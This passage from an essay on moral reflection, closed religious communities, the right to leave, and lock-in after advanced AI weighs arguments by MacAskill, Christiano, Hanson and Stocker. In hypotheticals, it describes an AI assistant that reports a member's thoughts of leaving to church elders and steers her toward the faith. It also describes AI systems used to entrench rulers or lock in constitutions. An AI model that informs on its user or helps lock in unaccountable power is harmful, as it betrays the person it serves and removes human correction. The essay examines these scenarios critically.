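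Property can also keep people from leaving. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court denied a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to members it had expelled for joining another church. They had worked all their lives in the colony, a religious community that owns everything in common. In Shlegeris's future, a basic income would solve much of this problem, and an assistant could help people find a home and make friends. But a woman who left would still risk losing her family, and if people no longer died of old age, that separation could last for centuries.

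Monitoring might become a greater obstacle to leaving than poverty. If an assistant reports everything to the elders, they will know Hannah is thinking of leaving before she has decided. A real right to leave would include a private way to ask about it, an income the church can't withhold, and enough knowledge of the outside world to understand what she is choosing.

Defenders of closed communities can point out that most Amish people stay. Common estimates put the share of children raised Amish who join the church as adults at about 85 per cent. They become members by choosing baptism rather than by birth, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and many have a period of greater freedom beforehand. This is better evidence of consent than we have for many religions. White remarked in the 1972 case that many Amish children left when they grew up and had to make their way in the wider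 world.

But we can't learn why people stay from a retention rate. Suppose 85 out of 100 young adults join the church. All 85 might still choose it after ideal reflection. Or perhaps only 50 of them would, while 20 join to avoid losing their families and 15 because they can't picture any other life. We also can't assume that everyone who leaves has reflected well, since some may just want a car or have fallen in love with an outsider.

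Comparisons between groups are a little more informative. The sociologist Thomas Meyers reported in 1994 that, in a large Amish settlement in Indiana, people who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than people who had attended Amish schools. Perhaps public school gave students the knowledge and friends they needed to leave. But parents who chose public schools may also have been less strict.

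If the pastor's congregation kept 99.9 per cent of its young people, we could not conclude that they were content, because we would expect the same figure if the filters had worked perfectly. To find out whether they were, we would want to know how many stayed after they had spent time outside and could leave without losing their families.

### Votes and galaxies

A community can also affect people who never belonged to it. Shlegeris thinks the vote might go only to people alive when advanced AI arrived, and a rough calculation shows why. If each couple in a community raises six children and 85 per cent of them stay, each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. After ten generations the community would be more than 11,000 times its original size.

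Restricting the vote would prevent this, but if nobody died, the original members of closed communities could vote forever. Even a bloc with 4 per cent of the votes can decide an issue when everyone else splits 49 to 47.

This doesn't justify taking their votes away. Democracies don't ask citizens to prove that they have reflected well, and they have good reasons not to. A government could abuse a test of reflection as easily as officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. But claiming a right to be left alone doesn't give people a right to govern others. The congregation can't consistently demand control of its own filters and then vote to install them on everybody's assistants. Constitutional limits on what any majority may impose would protect outsiders from the congregation and the congregation from a secular majority.

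Resources are a harder problem. Suppose the congregation receives a share of the universe and does almost nothing with it. People who think this is a terrible waste may be right, but waste alone doesn't obviously wrong them. A man can't take his neighbour's garden just because he would grow better vegetables in it. People who object to the waste could offer to buy or trade for what the congregation doesn't use.

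That reply depends on the congregation's original share being fair. Nobody made the galaxies, and the people alive when they can first be claimed have no obvious right to exclude everyone who comes later. John Locke held that people could take unowned things if they left "enough, and as good" for others, and a permanent claim to a large part of a limited supply would be hard to reconcile with that condition. The congregation might also use its galaxies to raise billions of children behind the same filters, and those children would have the same claim to learn to think for themselves as the children in Hannah's Sunday school.

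## Whether there will be time to reflect

The congregation could claim its galaxies before any of its members had thought hard about what to do with them. Optimists may be right that people would give up their mistaken views after ideal reflection, but that tells us little about the future if people have to make the lasting choices first. This objection applies even to people who would gladly reflect for years and would all end up agreeing.

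In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill list several things that could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone would come to want it. Humanity could go extinct, or competition could produce a future that nobody chose. Mistaken ideas could spread because they are catchy, and a few might be so catchy that almost everyone who considered them would come to believe them. People could also make an early choice that later people cannot reverse in practice, which is called lock-in.

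### A temporary filter

Shlegeris sets the pastor's conversation within a year of AI systems becoming able to automate AI research. He expects that people will have to decide quickly, and without precedent, how much contact to have with the outside world, just when they have most reason to fear it. Suppose the pastor means to think the matter through properly. That spring, a swindler has used an AI to take a widow's savings after months of friendly messages, and two teenagers have stopped sleeping because of a game. The pastor installs the filters for one year and promises the members a vote at the end.

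By the time the members vote, they have spent a year hearing about the outside world from an assistant that the pastor set up to defend their faith. They no longer receive messages from friends who might have argued against the filters. If they ask the assistant whether the danger has passed, it can truthfully answer that the world outside has become stranger. They renew the filters, and a year later they renew them again with less discussion. Through repeated renewals, the filters can stay in place for a thousand years without anyone deciding that they should.

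Reflecting with outsiders may also seem risky at such a time. Christiano points out that when two people talk to learn from each other, each could manipulate the other. Each therefore has a reason to become cleverer faster, even if both would rather change slowly. They could separate and think alone, but when they met again, neither would know whether the other had decided to treat the meeting as a contest. A congregation that cut itself off to think safely might find it hard to resume contact with outsiders.

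People might also use technology to stop themselves from reconsidering their views. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says that people will probably be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. Someone else could choose to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that desire. A follower who did this out of fear would not want to undo it years later.

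### Moral judgment against the clock

In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), the psychologists Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig tested whether people judge moral dilemmas differently when they have to hurry. In one experiment they gave people either a short or a long time to respond, and in a second they told people either to answer fast or to think carefully. In the dilemmas that caused the most inner conflict, people who answered quickly were less willing to harm one person to save several. This fits a theory that we first recoil from causing harm and need time to overrule that feeling.

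Later experiments cast doubt on both the effect and the theory. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that time pressure affected neither their moral judgments nor their gifts to charity. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer at once and then again after thinking. Most of those who chose to save the larger number in their second answer had also chosen it in their first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a change in the opposite direction. The people they asked to reflect judged pushing a man in front of a trolley more harshly.

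So hurrying may sometimes change a verdict, but we can't predict which way, and the slower verdict isn't always better. These experiments also leave out much of what makes an early choice dangerous, because the participants had all the facts of an imaginary case and lacked only time to think about them. The pastor has months to think, but nobody yet knows how children turn out after growing up behind filters like his.

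### How an early choice becomes permanent

Competition can also leave a whole society without time to reflect. Suppose two countries would both like to spend ten years discussing what AI should be allowed to do. If each fears that the other will use those years to get ahead, both may proceed without the discussion. Something similar may have happened when farming spread. Farmers could feed more people on the same land than foragers, so they could take over the land whether or not farming made anyone happier. A world government could stop this pressure, as could dependable agreements between powerful countries or defences strong enough to protect groups that chose to go slowly.

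MacAskill's essay concerns choices whose effects would last about as long as civilization does. He worries about rulers who could change course but never will, so he doesn't limit lock-in to situations that nobody could escape. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They count a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards.

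Sceptics reply that history is always changing, so the effects of any choice eventually fade. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. In the past, rulers lost control because they died, couldn't determine what their successors would value, or had institutions that didn't reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks advanced AI could remove all three limits.

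For example, a dominant government could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government could then make every military and police robot obey that constitution, and store copies of the AI in several places. The working copies might change as they learned, so officials could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means. But Madison might have nothing sensible to say about the rights of a digital mind, and a society that had to obey him couldn't change his answer.

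Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Other rulers could design citizens who approved of them, without needing to spy on them. Even without a tyrant, parents might design children who shared the moral views of the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones think differently. If moral progress also depends on new generations thinking differently, designing children to share existing views could end it.

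Rulers could start with temporary power and extend it until it became permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their success depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. In the table, the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and each period is twice as long as the one before.

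| Periods completed | Total years | Chance of still ruling if the risk stays at 10 per cent per period | Chance if the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 5 | 310 | 59 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12 per cent | 81 per cent |

If the risk of losing power stays the same, the leaders will almost certainly lose it eventually, but if the risk halves each time, they will probably keep it indefinitely.

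An early division of resources could last even without a ruler to enforce it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first holds one can keep it. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. People might therefore divide up space soon after AI speeds up technological progress. A wiser generation could regret the division but might need the owners' consent to change it.

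All this is a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet, and MacAskill isn't certain of it. He guesses that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, by about a third. That would be an extraordinary reduction for one century, but later people could still influence most of the variance.

### Ten thousand years of thought

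MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity should think before making such choices, in a period they call the long reflection. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable, and only afterwards take irreversible steps such as settling other stars. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the idea, quotes suggested lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

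In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that people would have to make many of the big decisions before the reflection could begin. To end the danger of nuclear war, they might need a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill has suggested that people might also enhance their own intelligence beforehand. But whether to accept a world government or alter human nature is the kind of question people are meant to settle during the long reflection.

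Stocker also doubts that anyone could keep such a period going. Over 10,000 years, some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Any group that broke the agreement could start claiming the galaxy. If the chance of someone doing this were 1 in 1,000 each year, a ten-year pause would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting, but a 10,000-year pause would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent groups from breaking the agreement.

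A faster reflection might avoid this problem. Stocker cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done a million times in one second. But people would still have to make fateful choices while building it, and he doubts that more computation would settle ethics. Aristotle defended slavery partly because his society depended on it, and philosophers in the long reflection might likewise defend whatever had made their own society possible.

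Hanson is more concerned about small choices. Millions of people make similar decisions about where to live or what to buy, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. A world government that prevented such changes for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. The attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it if ending the static period required a strong consensus, because a small group could then prolong that period forever.

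One participant in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* answered that people could still make changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they forbade those irreversible even in principle. The reply was that with enough money and coordination, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Defenders of the long reflection therefore have to say how hard a change must be to undo before they would forbid it. Another participant couldn't imagine governments funding research on Alzheimer's disease while banning, for thousands of years, any treatment that let people live beyond 120.

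*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans can't safely build or oversee powerful AI, or serve as the model for its values, and that this is a deeper problem than a lack of time. If so, more time to think wouldn't help unless people also became better at noticing and correcting their own faults.

### Letting machines do the competing

Christiano wants to protect reflection without stopping competition. Aligned AI systems would earn money, fight any wars and keep their users safe, so a country could stay strong while its citizens took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. Users would then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gained.

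He acknowledges that people who are thinking still need to talk to each other, which leaves them open to manipulation. He also acknowledges that they might want to promise each other fair treatment before anyone knows who will end up with the most power, but the AIs may settle who does while the people are still talking. One critic added that in an unfamiliar situation, an AI may not be able to tell what its user wants, so she would have to decide in a hurry after all.

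Competition also does some good, because communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to those that reason well. If AIs protected everyone's share, a community could believe absurd things forever without losing influence. The pastor's congregation, for example, could go on teaching that the Earth is young. Dai thinks this danger is serious. He argues that the habits of reasoning we inherited from the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in wealth. He doubts that many people know how to reason well without such pressure.

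Christiano replied that he saw little evidence that societies would get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai guessed that we would lose more than half of the future's potential value through poor deliberation. Christiano guessed that we would lose about 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Neither had data, but their disagreement matters less for policy than the gap between their guesses might imply. Christiano thinks the avoidable losses would come mainly from people locking in a poor view, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, which would also guard against much of what Dai fears.

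### Keeping choices open

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls this aim viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still get a good education, a society that doesn't know its goal can reduce the risk of catastrophe, keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill prefers this to designing a utopia, since past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also prefers it to solving problems one by one, because advanced AI will raise many at once and people will need some way to rank them.

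But MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. Whoever set them up would have to decide which options to protect and how to recognize a better argument. If they chose badly, their mistakes would be hard to correct. He sensibly calls his list provisional, but a real constitution would have to settle these points.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. The pastor's filters show that an end date isn't enough. His members had a vote, but they had spent the previous year behind the filters. The vote would have been fairer if the filters had switched off several months beforehand and stayed off unless a majority wanted them back. Governments could similarly lease star systems for a century instead of giving them away. But if star systems really are easy to defend, nobody may be able to evict a tenant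 who refuses to leave.

### Weeks rather than centuries

Leaders of AI companies have begun to propose delays, though much shorter ones. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

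Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the wait is meant to give people time to study the model. The article also quotes a critic, Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could halt it. This matters because officials with the power to extend a delay could use it to entrench themselves.

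On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As reported, both proposals are meant to give safety work time to catch up and to keep humans in control, and neither sets aside time for the public to discuss what advanced AI should be used for. The public could still use any delay for that discussion, but 90 days is very little time for a legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself illustrates how slow political institutions are by comparing them to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

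### What waiting costs

Delaying advanced AI can harm people who are alive now. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 60 million preventable deaths. More time for philosophical debate would not by itself justify that loss.

Christiano estimates that each year of delay in settling space would lose only about a billionth of the future's value. On that estimate, waiting 10,000 years would lose about 0.001 per cent, and would be worthwhile if it improved the expected result by more than that. People can postpone dividing up the galaxies without postponing a cure for cancer, so this calculation is compatible with the one about medicine. A general slowdown of AI, however, could delay both, so its supporters also have to consider the patients who might wait longer for treatment.

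Opponents of delay can also point out that people keep thinking after they make a decision. Voters can repeal a law, and Hannah can leave her church at fifty. AI may make reflection much faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect each person to be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years. Those simulations could finish before the first spacecraft left, although someone would still have to choose which process of reflection to simulate.

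People who prefer to think with their own brains would need longer. Christiano had expected plenty of time for reflection before anyone left the solar system. A commenter pointed out that spacecraft might be ready before biological humans had made up their minds. Christiano conceded that the time he had imagined for such thinking, at least ten years and perhaps a generation, might not be realistic. His best guess, which he didn't think was especially likely to be right, was that people would quickly agree to protect the shares of those who wanted to go slowly, and that they would then decide over years or decades.

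An agreement of that kind would answer much of the objection, if people could still change their minds when they were ready. People can be vaccinated before their congregation has made up its mind about Genesis. But a procedure that would leave a girl unable to doubt Genesis can wait, because she could still ask for it at thirty, and if she had it at six she would never ask to have it undone.
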